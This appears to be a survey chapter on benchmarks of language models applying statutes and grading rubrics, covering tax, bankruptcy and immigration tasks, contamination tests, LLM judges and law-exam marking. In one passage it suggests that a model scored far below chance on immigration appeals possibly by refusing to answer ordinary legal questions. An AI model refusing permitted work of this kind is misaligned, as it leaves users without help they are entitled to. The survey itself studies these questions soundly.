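The two sets of results cover different tax years and set-ups, so the difference between them doesn't measure a year's progress. The gain from web search suggests that many of the errors came from missing or outdated figures, though a search can also turn up explanations of the rules. Without searching, GPT-6 got 83% of individual cells right. If its errors were independent, almost no return would be perfect, so they must be concentrated in some of the returns, as one would expect when a mistake on one line carries over to later lines.

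### Cases chosen because models failed

*DeonticBench* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, April 2026) is the largest collection so far. It has 6,232 tasks, of which 5,314 are yes-or-no questions about state housing law. The rest come from SARA, RuleArena's baggage problems, and a new set of 242 immigration appeals.

The immigration set draws on decisions that the US Administrative Appeals Office made between 2022 and 2025. A model receives the relevant law and the facts, and must decide whether the office accepted or dismissed the appeal. In one case, the authorities declared a bond breached because the foreign national whose appearance it guaranteed did not appear. The bond's owner argued that the notice to appear had given no time or place for the hearing, but the office dismissed the appeal. Dou and colleagues balanced the set between accepted and dismissed appeals, although only a fifth of the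 usable decisions were acceptances. They also counted an appeal as accepted if the office sent it back for further review, often because evidence was missing, so a model could be marked wrong for correctly concluding that an applicant had not yet proved eligibility.

The published scores cover only "hard" subsets, 251 tasks in all. To find candidates, Dou and colleagues had o3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each write two Prolog programs for every task. A task counted as potentially hard if any of the six programs failed. People then removed the noisy or ambiguous tasks, and the researchers kept some of the rest for testing and returned the others to the training data.

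The table gives the best score of any unmodified model that answered without writing a program. The scores for tax owed and baggage fees are accuracies, counting answers within one dollar as correct. The others are macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two possible answers. Random guessing would score about 50 on this measure if the two answers are equally common.

| Subject | Hard tasks | Best model | Score | 95% range |
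|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax owed | 35 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 41.2 | 25.7–57.1 |
| Tax, true or false | 30 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.0 | 53.0–85.6 |
| Baggage fees | 80 | GPT-5.2-Codex | 47.0 | 36.3–57.5 |
| Immigration appeals | 28 | GPT-5.1 | 71.5 | 55.1–88.1 |
| Housing law | 78 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 32.1 | 24.0–41.5 |

These figures do not represent performance on ordinary cases, because the researchers chose tasks that a model had already failed. The selection was biased against the three models used to make it, since a failure by any of them could put a task into the subset. It also favored tasks where models had difficulty writing programs, which is different from difficulty applying the law.

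Results on the whole of SARA show how much selecting hard cases can affect accuracy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 70% of the tax bills right in the study by Kordjamshidi and colleagues and 41% of the hard ones here. GPT-5.1 got 82% and 16%. Selection alone cannot explain the gap for GPT-5.1, because 82% accuracy means about 17 mistakes in the whole set, while 16% means about 29 in the 35 hard cases. The two teams' prompts or model settings must have differed in a way that greatly affected the results.

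These ranges are too wide to rank the leading models. On the true-or-false tax questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 70.0, Kimi K2 68.4 and Qwen3-235B 66.5, and swapping a single case could reorder them. Choosing the best of 11 models also overstates the winner's ability, since some of its lead will be luck. The ranges do support the conclusion that none of these models came close to solving the hard tax bills or baggage problems by answering directly. On immigration appeals, even the best model might do little better than chance.

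Two of the low scores probably measure something other than legal reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 7.2 on the immigration appeals, far worse than guessing. The scoring counts an unusable answer as wrong, so the model may often have refused to answer or ignored the required format.

On housing law, all 11 models scored between 17 and 32, which is also below what guessing would score. Because the questions are yes-or-no, the models must mostly agree on answers that the key marks wrong. They may share a misreading, or the key may be wrong. One of the benchmark's examples asks whether eviction cases in Michigan are first heard in municipal court. The reference answer is yes, but the statute supplied gives that role to municipal courts in places where no district court operates. A careful lawyer could reasonably answer "only in some places", and might well say no if forced to choose.

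### Wrong rules and wrong sums

A wrong tax bill can come from choosing the wrong provision, misrecording a fact or miscalculating. Dou and colleagues sorted the errors of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and o3 on hard tasks where every attempt had failed. They did this only for attempts that wrote a program, because a program shows which rule and which facts the model used. These are the shares when the models had no worked examples:

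| Subject | Wrong rule | Wrong facts | Calculation | Programming fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax owed | 35% | 52% | 13% | – |
| Tax, true or false | 47% | 42% | 12% | – |
| Baggage fees | 12% | 6% | 75% | 7% |
| Immigration appeals | 77% | – | – | 23% |
| Housing law | 94% | – | – | 7% |

In tax, the models got facts wrong, such as someone's filing status or dependents, more often than they made arithmetic errors. This agrees with the review of GPT-4's answers in 2023, which found only misreadings. In immigration and housing law, the models' main problem was choosing the wrong rule.

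The mistakes behind the high figure for baggage fees lie in how the model set up the calculation, because a program does the arithmetic. For example, a business-class passenger checks four bags, one of which weighs 54 pounds, and two of the four can go free. Free bags have a higher weight limit, so the passenger should check the 54-pound bag as one of them, which cuts its surcharge from $100 to $30. The other three bags incur surcharges of $200 each whether or not they are among the free bags. With the ticket and the basic fees, the correct total is $1,166, but a model that counts the 54-pound bag as a paid bag gets $1,236. That model may add correctly, but it has not found the cheapest arrangement the rules allow.

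### Complications in a bankruptcy case

It is hard to tell from SARA or DeonticBench which feature of a case causes an error, because real cases differ in many ways at once. OpenExempt, Servantez and colleagues' generator of American bankruptcy problems, can add one complication at a time. Protecting the property of a debtor who files for bankruptcy takes five steps: finding which states' exemptions are available and whether federal ones are, matching each asset to exemptions, applying the dollar limits, calculating the total left unprotected, and writing the best overall plan.

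The table shows how GPT-5, a model from 2025, responded to each complication. All the scores are F1.

| Complication | Task | Simplest version | Hardest version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five past residences instead of one | Finding the available exemptions | 1.00 | 0.67 | −0.34 |
| Irrelevant facts | Best overall plan | 0.84 | 0.53 | −0.32 |
| Opinions about the law or the assets | Best overall plan | 0.84 | 0.74 | −0.10 |
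| Irrelevant facts and opinions | Best overall plan | 0.84 | 0.45 | −0.39 |
| Eight assets instead of two | Best overall plan | – | – | −0.03 |

A debtor's past residences determine which state's exemptions apply. If the debtor lived in one state for the whole 730 days before filing, that state's exemptions apply. Otherwise, the exemptions are those of the state where the debtor spent the largest part of the 180 days before that period. With more moves, the model has to reconstruct a longer timeline and is more likely to need the 180-day rule. GPT-5's score fell from 0.85 with three residences to 0.69 with four, and the other reasoning models' scores fell at the same point. With five residences, all six models scored between 0.67 and 0.71.

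Mistakes about the governing law carried through to later tasks. In cases with four residences and six assets, Servantez and colleagues told GPT-5 which exemptions were available. Its score rose from 0.71 to 0.98 for matching assets to exemptions, and from 0.65 to 0.92 for calculating the total left unprotected. Most of its trouble with those tasks had come from using the wrong state's law. Help with the later tasks was less reliable. When the researchers supplied only the correct matches between assets and exemptions, GPT-5's score for the unprotected total fell slightly, to 0.59.

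The irrelevant facts resemble those in a real file. One debtor spends 28 days in Arizona on a boating course, which doesn't change where the debtor lives, and receives tax forms for a nephew's savings account. Such details barely affected GPT-5's scores in the first four tasks but lowered its score sharply in the last. They lowered o3's score for the best plan from 0.88 to 0.15, but its score for the unprotected total only from 0.87 to 0.76. Both tasks require the same allocation of exemptions, so o3 could usually find it. Some of the drop in the best-plan score may come from how o3 wrote out the plan, for instance by listing an asset that the debtor doesn't own.

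The number of assets had little effect on the strongest models, but Llama 4 Scout, a smaller model, lost 0.35 on the overall plan when the number rose from two to eight. Scores were low in the advanced cases, which combine five residences, six to eight assets and misleading statements. No model scored above 0.63 on any task in these cases, and GPT-5 scored 0.40 on the overall plan. All the models tested date from 2025 or earlier.

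### Reading the statute or remembering it

Statutes are convenient for testing because their text is public, but a model may know the real tax code and answer from memory without reading the version it was given. GPT-3 did this to some extent in 2023. When asked about a tax provision without being shown it, the model confidently described the next subparagraph instead, which covers brothers and sisters. SARA's cases and answers have also been online since 2020, so a model may have seen them in training, a problem researchers call contamination.

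Kordjamshidi and colleagues tested for contamination with a multiple-choice quiz. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reworded each SARA case four ways without changing its meaning. A first quiz offered the four rewordings and "none of the above", and showed which answer positions a model tended to avoid. In a second quiz, the original case replaced a rewording in one of those positions, and the model had to pick the text that matched the dataset. The contamination score is the model's success rate corrected for chance, with the same formula as Cohen's kappa.

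The researchers then created three versions with different numbers. One changed incomes and other figures in the cases by up to 30%, another changed figures in the statutes, and the third changed both. A memorised amount would usually be wrong in all three. The table shows how often models calculated the exact tax owed.

| Model | Contamination score | Original | Cases changed | Statutes changed | Both changed |
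|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 91–92% | 81% | 74% | 75% | 73% |
| GPT-5.2 | 67–73% | 73% | 65% | 68% | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 56–61% | 70% | 61% | 66% | 54% |
| GPT-5.1 | 47–57% | 82% | 72% | 77% | 66% |
| GPT-4.1 | 31–37% | 42% | 38% | 49% | 32% |
| GPT-4o | 25–29% | 10% | 10% | 20% | 15% |

The contamination score does not directly measure the share of cases a model has memorised, because a capable model that had never seen the dataset might still pick out the original if the rewordings sound slightly unnatural. Running the quiz on unpublished cases would show how often this happens. The scores do make it likely that newer models have seen SARA, but newer models are also better at reasoning, so either factor could explain their higher accuracy on the original cases.

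The results with changed numbers are more informative. Across all 12 models, average accuracy on the amounts fell from 58% to 53% with changed cases, 56% with changed statutes and 50% with both. Familiarity with the originals seems to have helped somewhat. But Gemini 3 Pro, which had by far the highest contamination score, calculated three-quarters of the bills correctly under statutes that existed nowhere else. It lost eight percentage points when both parts changed, half as much as GPT-5.1, whose contamination score is much lower. If accuracy depended mainly on recall, Gemini 3 Pro should have lost more than GPT-5.1.

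Kordjamshidi and colleagues go further and conclude that contamination substantially inflates the reported scores. They rely partly on the true-or-false questions that involve numbers, where the falls are larger. Gemini 3 Pro's score fell from 99% to 86% when the cases were changed, 84% when the statutes were changed and 75% when both were, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o stayed between 80% and 84% throughout. One would expect this pattern if the newer models had memorised the originals.

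There are other explanations, though. When the researchers changed the cases, they made false statements by shifting the correct tax by only 1–5%, so a model whose calculation is slightly off can no longer tell true from false. The newer models also all score between 83% and 86% when only the cases or only the statutes change. That suggests that every model is marked wrong on the same questions, perhaps because the reference answers are faulty. The researchers checked the changed statutes by hand but only some of the changed cases. Models that translated the cases into Prolog mostly scored above 90% on these questions, but this doesn't show that the reference answers are correct, because the same Prolog rules produced them.

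Rewording the cases without changing any numbers had almost no effect. GPT-5 scored 90% on both versions of the questions that need no calculation, and GPT-5.2 rose from 86% to 92%. The models evidently do not rely on memory of the exact sentences to answer those questions, although they could still remember the underlying situations or the real law.

In the case of Alice and Bob, at least, GPT-4 worked from the statute it was given. Blair-Stanek and colleagues ran the case three times with SARA's edited text, and GPT-4 answered $10,597.68 each time. That is wrong under the actual law for 2018, so the model was not simply applying the real tax code. It could have memorised the answer from the dataset, but when the researchers restored the missing subsection with the lower rates and changed nothing else, GPT-4 applied the new rates in place of the old ones and answered $6,216.72, a figure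 that SARA does not contain.

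## Grading against rubrics

A tax bill has one correct amount, but nobody can list in advance every essay or legal opinion that deserves a good mark. Graders therefore often use rubrics, which replace one large decision with many small ones. For *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), experts wrote 20 to 43 criteria for each of 101 research tasks. Each criterion has a weight between −5 and 5, and a negative weight marks a fault such as a false statement. The score of a report is

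S = Σ(weight × m) / Σ(positive weights),

where m is 1 if the criterion's description fits the report and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a rubric has three desirable features with weights 5, 3 and 2, and one fault with weight −4. A report with the first two features and the fault scores (5 + 3 − 4)/10, or 40%. The model judge only has to answer four yes-or-no questions, and a program can do the sum.

*LexRubric* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies the same method to 649 Chinese legal questions, with up to ten points per criterion. In one question, an owner has mortgaged a car to B, pledged it to C, and failed to pay D, who repaired it and is keeping it. The model being graded correctly answered that D gets paid first, then B, then C. It earned ten points for the order and eight for each of two supporting reasons. It earned nothing on a criterion that required it to cite Article 456 of the Civil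 Code *and* state that D's kind of claim comes first. The answer stated the rule but didn't cite the article. Under the benchmark's guidelines, experts should put only one requirement in each criterion, but this one has two.

### A criterion with an exception

Two requirements joined by "and" are the easiest kind of compound criterion. Exceptions are harder. Suppose an essay rubric has this criterion:

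> Cites two sources, unless the task is opinion, in which case states a counterargument.

O means that the task is an opinion piece, S means that the essay cites two sources, and C means that it states a counterargument. The essay passes if (¬O ∧ S) ∨ (O ∧ C). The exception has a depth of only 1, but it also replaces the general requirement with a new one, as the exceptions in SafePyramid do. The table compares the correct result with three ways of getting it wrong.

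| Task | Two sources | Counterargument | Correct result | Grader who ignores the exception | Grader who wants both in opinion pieces | Score if split into two criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| report | yes | yes | pass | pass | pass | 2/2 |
| report | yes | no | pass | pass | pass | 1/2 |
| report | no | yes | fail | fail | fail | 1/2 |
| report | no | no | fail | fail | fail | 0/2 |
| opinion | yes | yes | pass | pass | pass | 2/2 |
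| opinion | yes | no | fail | **pass** | fail | 1/2 |
| opinion | no | yes | pass | **fail** | **fail** | 1/2 |
| opinion | no | no | fail | fail | fail | 0/2 |

The grader who ignores the exception wrongly passes one of the eight cases and wrongly fails another. If the eight cases are equally common, this grader passes as many essays as a correct one, so a department that monitors only the pass rate won't notice the errors.

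The last column shows the marks essays get if someone splits the criterion into "cites two sources" and "states a counterargument" and drops the condition. Four kinds of essay then get half marks, although two should pass and two should fail. Splitting works if the grader also answers whether the task is an opinion piece and a program combines the three answers.

Even a judge that reads the criterion correctly is less reliable on it than on an atomic one. Suppose the judge gets each of the three facts right 95% of the time, and its errors are independent. If an essay has both features or neither, the task type doesn't matter, and the verdict is right 95% of the time. If the essay has only one of them, the verdict is right only if the judge gets both the task type and the relevant feature right, or both the task type and the other feature wrong. The chance of that is 0.95² + 0.05², or 90.5%.

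A rubric written for a single task avoids the problem because its author knows whether the task is an opinion piece and can include only the criterion that applies. A department-wide rubric has to state the condition, and the grader has to check whether it holds.

### Why judge benchmarks contain few compound criteria

Advice on writing rubrics usually discourages compound criteria. The guidelines in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) recommend splitting most criteria that contain "and". For example, a criterion that George Washington was the first US president and served two terms becomes two criteria, one for each fact. Both requirements remain, but an answer with only one of the facts now gets half the credit.

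*GIM* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that combine several kinds of thinking, also requires that the score on one criterion never depend on another, which rules out criteria that apply only if an earlier one is met. *LexRubric* has a similar rule. These rules are sensible for consistent grading, but they keep the hardest criteria out of the tests researchers use to measure judges.

Peng and colleagues also removed criteria with several independent conditions from their benchmark, RuVerBench. Its scores therefore measure how well models apply atomic criteria, and would probably be lower for rules like the one about sources and counterarguments. A few criteria with several parts remain. One requires a table row to include a study's title, its statistical test and its findings on industry diversification. Human labellers were told to pass such a criterion only if the output meets every mandatory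 condition.

### Accuracy on atomic criteria

RuVerBench, released in June 2026, contains 2,458 items. They cover research reports, which average about 7,100 tokens, and transcripts of AI systems writing software, which average about 49,400. The transcripts are harder to judge because the evidence may be in a tool call, a failed attempt or a later repair. The table shows the balanced accuracy of four leading models from spring 2026, averaged over the categories of criteria.

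| Judge | Research reports | Weakest category | Coding transcripts | Weakest category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.7 | numbers and facts, 93.8 | 86.5 | planning, 83.7 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 92.2 | numbers, 90.4 | 84.3 | planning, 81.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7 | facts, 90.3 | 85.0 | tool use, 81.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4 | logic, 86.4 | 89.4 | task, 86.4 |
| Human labellers | 94.5 | – | 90.5 | – |

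The best models are close to the human average on both kinds of work, but the two groups of human labellers scored differently on coding transcripts. The hired annotators scored 94.8 and the researchers' internal group 86.2, with GPT-5.4 between them. The comparison favours the humans, because wherever the two groups agreed, their verdict became the reference answer. If both groups missed the same line in a long transcript, they were marked right and a model that noticed it was marked wrong.

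Across all 18 models, criteria about logic and facts were the hardest in research reports, and criteria about tool use and project rules were the hardest in coding. Format was the easiest category for research reports. The figures for single categories in coding are imprecise because only 145 of the 843 coding items are failures, and tool use makes up about a tenth of the items. If failures are spread evenly, about 16 of them involve tool use, and one extra mistake on those 16 lowers a judge's score for that category by about three points.

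### Near misses and invented requirements

When Peng and colleagues read the models' explanations, they found two main kinds of error. One was accepting partial evidence. In the table-row example, Qwen3.5-27B passed a row that gave the market, the period and the main conclusion, none of which the criterion required. Gemini 3.1 Pro made a subtler mistake of this kind. A project rule required the AI system to read any file before editing it, and the system had edited a file it had just created. Gemini passed the system on the grounds that it already had the file's contents, an exception the rule doesn't contain.

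Judges also make the opposite error of adding a requirement. One criterion treated software filters that detect copied public code as a way of reducing a risk. A research report described these filters, but Claude Opus 4.7 failed it for not explicitly calling them a necessary measure. On coding transcripts, GPT-5.4 often treated optional or untriggered conditions as requirements. A judge with this habit would probably fail a factual report for lacking a counterargument, even though the criterion requires one only in opinion pieces. RuVerBench leaves out most compound criteria, but the errors judges make on it suggest how they might misapply such criteria.

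The leading models often made different mistakes. The errors of Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by an average of 16% on research reports and 21% on coding transcripts. If overlap means the number of items both models in a pair misjudged divided by the number at least one misjudged, independent judges with similar error rates would overlap by only about 4% and 7%, so the models' overlap was three or four times what chance would produce.

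Cheaper models from autumn 2026 repeat errors more often. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with classifiers that return probabilities and write no explanation. On the wrong verdicts in which one classifier, Jev, was most confident, the language models gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. In some of these cases the human label may be the doubtful one, which would also make all the judges look wrong together. The study covers both yes-or-no questions and graded scales, which leave human raters more room to follow conventions that the rubric doesn't state.

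### A separate score for conditional criteria

Only one of these benchmarks reports a separate score for conditional criteria. Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *RubricEval*, published in March, built 3,486 items from existing tests of how well models follow instructions. Each item contains an instruction, a model's response and one criterion. The labels come mostly from other models, in three rounds:

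- Four models applied each full checklist. Pan and colleagues discarded the criteria on which all four agreed.
- The same four models judged each remaining criterion separately. If they now agreed, their verdict became the label and the item joined the easy set (2,034 items).
- If they still disagreed, o3 and DeepSeek-R1 read their reasons and decided. If these two agreed, the item joined the hard set (1,452 items). Otherwise it was dropped.

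The scores below are balanced accuracies on the hard set.

| Judge | Score | Role in labelling the hard set |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 84.8 | final decision |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83.0 | none |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79.9 | none |
| gpt-oss-120b | 75.9 | none |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 73.6 | final decision |
| GPT-5.1 | 72.3 | none |
| GPT-4.1 | 63.1 | earlier rounds |
| GPT-4o | 56.0 | none |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 55.7 | earlier rounds |

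o3 helped set the labels it was then tested on, which probably raised its score. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4.1 were among the four original judges, which probably lowered their scores, because the hard set contains only items on which those judges disagreed. At least one of the four was wrong on every item, so their average accuracy in that round cannot have exceeded 75%. Claude's score is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy on ordinary criteria. The labels also contain errors. In a trial against human verdicts, the labelling method was right on 85.4% of disputed cases, so even a flawless judge might score only about 85 on the hard set.

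Pan and colleagues also sorted the criteria into 13 types and measured four judges' accuracy on each. One type, "conditional logic", covers criteria where what the response must do depends on a condition, such as giving a specified error message if it cannot answer a question about a court case.

| Judge | Conditional criteria | All criteria |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 84.8% | 86.2% |
| o3-mini | 80.9% | 81.4% |
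| Qwen3-235B | 78.0% | 77.5% |
| GPT-4o | 71.8% | 71.2% |

Conditional criteria were about as easy for the judges as the rest. Most judges did worse than their own average on criteria about staying on topic, following a format, completing a task, keeping up a persona and meeting general standards of quality. These criteria either need close checking or leave much to interpretation.

Conditions may still cause difficulty. The example has one condition and no exception, whereas the essay criterion gives a different requirement for each type of task. The way the benchmark was built may also hide a difference. Pan and colleagues dropped criteria that were easy for the first four models and those on which the final two disagreed, which tends to make the remaining types equally difficult. If conditional criteria survived the first cut more often than others, that would suggest they are harder in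 a way the accuracy figures don't show.

In the same study, Pan and colleagues call "compositional" instructions the hardest for judges, which seems to conflict with the previous result. These instructions contain branches or sequences, such as "if the text is a poem, do X; otherwise do Y". On the hard set, nine of the 12 judges had their lowest macro F1 on this group, but by balanced accuracy it was the lowest group for five judges and the highest for four. The group has only 110 hard items, so a measure that is sensitive to how many of them pass can easily change the order. A branching instruction can also come with a simple criterion.

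The evidence on compound criteria is limited. RubricEval shows that models from 2025 and earlier handle single conditions about as well as other criteria, but none of the benchmarks here measures judges separately on rubric items with exceptions or counter-exceptions. The results on statutes and safety policies are a better guide to how models handle such items, even though they come from a different kind of task.

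### What partial credit does to agreement

Many rubrics let a grader award something between a pass and a fail. Sharma and colleagues had nine experts apply their criteria to 303 research reports and choose "satisfied", "partially satisfied" or "not satisfied". They compared the experts' verdicts with those of GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. With three levels, the macro F1 between humans and models was between 0.53 and 0.57. Counting "partially satisfied" as "not satisfied" raised it to between 0.72 and 0.76.

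Merging two levels raises agreement even if no grader changes a single verdict. Here is an invented set of 100 verdicts:

| | Model: satisfied | Model: partial | Model: not satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human: satisfied | 40 | 8 | 2 |
| Human: partial | 8 | 8 | 9 |
| Human: not satisfied | 2 | 5 | 18 |

The graders agree on 66 verdicts, and the macro F1 is 0.60. Counting "partial" as "not satisfied" removes the 14 disagreements between those two levels and raises agreement to 80 and the macro F1 to 0.80, although the model judges no better than before.

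Chance agreement also affects this comparison. If the verdicts are equally common, random guessing scores about 0.33 with three levels and 0.50 with two, a difference almost as large as the one Sharma and colleagues found. Rescaled so that chance is 0 and perfect agreement is 1, the averages are about 0.32 with three levels and 0.46 with two. Partial credit therefore seems to make agreement harder, but the effect is smaller than it appears in the raw scores.

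Sharma and colleagues conclude that partial credit adds ambiguity without better distinguishing good reports from bad ones. Partial credit raised the score of Google's research system from 61.5% to 67.7% but did not change the ranking of the three systems.

For a compound criterion, the middle level can also hide a misreading. If a criterion joins two requirements with "and", an answer that meets one of them can reasonably get half credit. But suppose a criterion requires two sources, except in opinion pieces, which need only a counterargument. An opinion piece that cites two sources but has no counterargument shouldn't get half credit. A judge that awards half the points for the sources has partly ignored the exception, and the final score doesn't show this.

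Language models disagree with human raters more on scales with more levels. On yes-or-no criteria for chemistry answers and medical advice, the three models that Rao and Callison-Burch tested matched the human label 70–80% of the time. On graded criteria for essays by learners of English, they chose the same level as the human raters 14–30% of the time, while a single human rater matched the others 51% of the time. The models also agreed more with one another than with the humans, averaging 0.38 and 0.18 respectively on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

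Much of this seems to be a difference in severity. On six of the seven graded datasets, all three language models gave lower marks on average than the human raters. For nearly half of the essay labels, the raters' average fell exactly between two levels and the researchers rounded it up, so a slightly stricter judge would fail to match many of them. On one set of long answers, though, all three models matched the labels more often than individual raters did. On a set of chatbot replies, always predicting the same level was right 60% of the time, and none of the three models did better than 55%.

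### Marking law exams

In a German law exam, students write a legal opinion on a set of facts. They must state each legal question, set out the conditions of the relevant rule, test the facts against those conditions and reach a conclusion. The examiner therefore has to judge how well the student applied multi-clause rules, often over many pages.

Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2026) tested a model judge in *BenGER* on 45 such opinions, 15 written by people, 15 by people using AI and 15 by models. The judge, GPT-5.4-mini, compared each opinion with a reference solution and awarded up to 100 points under ten general criteria, such as completeness and the use of the facts. Three reviewers also marked each opinion, without knowing who had written it or seeing the other reviewers' marks.

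The judge's marks had a correlation of 0.76 with the reviewers' average. The mean difference was almost zero because marks above and below the reviewers' average cancelled out. On a single opinion, the judge was typically 10.8 points away from that average. The pass mark is 50, so an error of that size could easily change the result for a student near it. The kappa for agreement on pass or fail was 0.60.

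The three reviewers also disagreed widely, with an average gap of 23.9 points between the highest and lowest marks. By that standard the judge performs like an ordinary examiner, though the two figures are not directly comparable because an average of three marks varies less than a single mark. The judge was less reliable on opinions written by models, where the correlation fell to 0.64. It differed most from the humans on presentation and on results reached by a different route from the reference solution.

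*LexRubric* instead uses 12,337 specific yes-or-no criteria. Three experts applied the criteria to six models' answers to a sample of 50 questions. The benchmark's judge, Qwen3.6-27B, gave the same verdict as an expert 79.4% of the time on average, with a kappa of 0.589. That is well below the strongest models' agreement on RuVerBench, but it is unclear how much of the gap is due to the judge's errors, because the experts' agreement with one another on single criteria would limit how closely any judge could match them. When the researchers ranked the graded models by score, Qwen's order matched the experts' for 90% of pairs and other model judges' for about 99%. The second figure is partly due to easier comparisons, since it covers 18 models, some of them very weak, while the experts ranked only six.

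The most useful comparison would grade the same answers against both atomic and compound criteria. Chinese legal benchmarks come close to this. LexRubric criticises an earlier benchmark, PLawBench, for items that bundle several requirements. The scores from PLawBench's judges correlated with experts' scores at 0.72 to 0.86, according to *SoK*, a survey of legal grading (Nagl, 2026). But LexRubric reports agreement on single verdicts rather than correlations between scores, so this evidence doesn't show which is more accurate.

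Specific grading instructions seem to help, but not always. The survey describes a study in which GPT-5 marked German law exams. Without a sample solution or a grading scheme, its agreement with human marks was 0.31 in criminal law and 0.58 in public law, on a scale where 1 is perfect. With both, it was 0.60 and 0.91. The same additions made GPT-5.1's agreement worse.

### Applying a standard or matching the marks

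The survey, from October 2026, argues that agreement with human marks is the wrong definition of good grading. Nagl, who also led the work on BenGER, bases the argument on examination law. A grade applies a stated standard to an answer that may legitimately differ from the model solution, and the examiner must be able to justify the grade. In Germany, an examiner may not mark a defensible, well-argued solution as wrong, even if most colleagues would have decided the point differently. A language model that always predicted the average mark examiners would give each answer could break this rule repeatedly and still correlate very well with human marks.

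The law also forbids examiners to penalise one error twice, which turns the marking scheme itself into a multi-clause rule. Suppose the answer to question A decides whether step B arises. The correct treatment of a student who never discusses B depends on why it is missing:

| Answer to A | Treatment of B |
|---|---|
| Defensibly "no" | B does not arise, so its absence costs nothing, unless the task asks for B anyway |
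| Wrongly "no" | What follows from the error is not a second error, and the examiner decides how much the first one weighs |
| "Yes", but B is missing | The student loses the points for B |

The rubric also needs a rule for what total to mark out of when a student can defensibly stop early. If A is worth four points and B six, marking out of ten limits a student who defensibly stops after A to 40%, while marking out of four would give that student full marks for less work. Nagl found no tests of automatic graders on defensible alternatives or on errors that follow from earlier ones.

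A Polish study in the survey shows how a model grader can miss a rule that overrides the points. Models wrote three judgments for the exam that admits members to the appeals board for public procurement. The official committee failed all three for fundamental legal errors, awarding between 8 and 37 points out of 100. A model grader, given the committee's criteria and the correct legal analysis, awarded them 85 to 90. It apparently credited their strengths without letting the fundamental errors outweigh them. A clause stating that such an error fails the whole judgment might have prevented this, but the researchers did not test one.

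There are still practical reasons to rely on agreement. No program can calculate the correct mark for a free-text opinion, and asking experts to judge whether each mark is justified would mean marking everything again. Comparing a sample of marks is cheap. In *LexRubric*, having three experts score answers to 50 questions cost about $221. Experts also disagree about what the standard requires, so a test that treats one expert's view as correct may only hide the dispute.

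Nagl and colleagues therefore treat human marks as a range of plausible judgements, and test whether a judge could replace one of the reviewers. The test compares how close the judge and that reviewer come to the other reviewers' marks, and makes some allowance for the judge's lower cost. On human-written opinions, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Opus 4.7 each passed against three of the five reviewers. With so few reviewers, the 95% range for GPT-5.4-mini's success rate runs from 15% to 95%. In a separate comparison using the mark given by the person who wrote the task, GPT-5.4-mini again did well enough to replace three of the five reviewers on human-written opinions, but none on model-written ones.

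Agreement with human marks is a fair test of whether a judge is as good as the people who now do the marking, but it is weaker evidence that either is applying the rubric. Human marks for law exams tend to rise with the length of the answer, for example, so a judge that rewards length would agree with them for a bad reason. Agreement on ordinary answers is also little evidence that a judge applies rare clauses correctly. The late-essay grader was almost always right but never applied the counter-exception.

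Some checks need few human marks. Nagl proposes giving a judge altered versions of one answer, after fixing how the mark may change for each. Padding must not raise the mark, a paraphrase must not change it, and removing a decisive reason must lower it. The essay criterion can be checked the same way. An essay with two sources and no counterargument should pass if the task is a report but fail if it is an opinion piece. Such checks find only the faults that someone thought to look for, and an expert still has to decide which alternative solutions are defensible.

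## Rules that do not settle the case

German examiners must accept defensible solutions because legal rules do not always settle a case. Most of the benchmarks described so far still allow only one correct answer per case. A rule may not determine a single answer for at least three reasons. It may contain an open-textured term, such as "reasonable", that takes judgement to apply. Two of its clauses may conflict, with no stated priority between them. Its drafters may not have foreseen the case.

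### Vehicles in the park

The best-known example of an open-textured term comes from Hart's *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958). A rule that bans vehicles from a public park plainly covers a car, but it is unclear whether it covers a bicycle, roller skates or a toy car. Hart argued that a general word has a core of settled cases and a "penumbra" of debatable ones, which share some features with the standard case and lack others. Logic cannot decide the debatable cases, because the rule implies that a vehicle must stay out but not that a bicycle is a vehicle. Someone has to take responsibility for deciding that. The formula for the late-essay rule has the same gap, since it cannot determine whether a pharmacist's note is a medical certificate.

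Some words have hardly any core of meaning. In *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, Schauer (2008) gives the example of a former Montana speed rule that required only "reasonable" and "prudent" driving. Other words have several distinct meanings. In *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) point out that "harmful" may refer to physical, emotional or reputational harm, and that even after someone has chosen emotional harm, it is still unclear where it begins. A safety policy can define which kind of harm it covers, but some uncertainty about where that harm begins will remain however long the definition gets.

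Two clauses can conflict even when their wording is clear. For example, a university might guarantee extensions to students with a disability plan, while one of its departments allows none on group projects. Both rules are easy to understand, but there is no rule for which takes priority, and better definitions of "extension" or "project" would not provide one.

The unforeseen case comes from Lon Fuller's *Positivism and Fidelity to Law* (1958), a reply to Hart. Suppose some residents want to put a Second World War truck, in perfect working order, on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. Fuller thought nobody could say whether the ban on vehicles applies without asking what it is for. He thought even the easy cases depend on purpose. We exclude an ordinary car without a second thought only because it would have to stay out whether the rule protects quiet or safety.

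Fuller's other example is a law against sleeping in railway stations. One man, waiting for a delayed train at 3 a.m., dozes off sitting upright. Another settles down with a blanket and pillow, but the police arrest him before he falls asleep. Only the first man slept, and Fuller asks whether a judge who fines only the second is unfaithful to the law.

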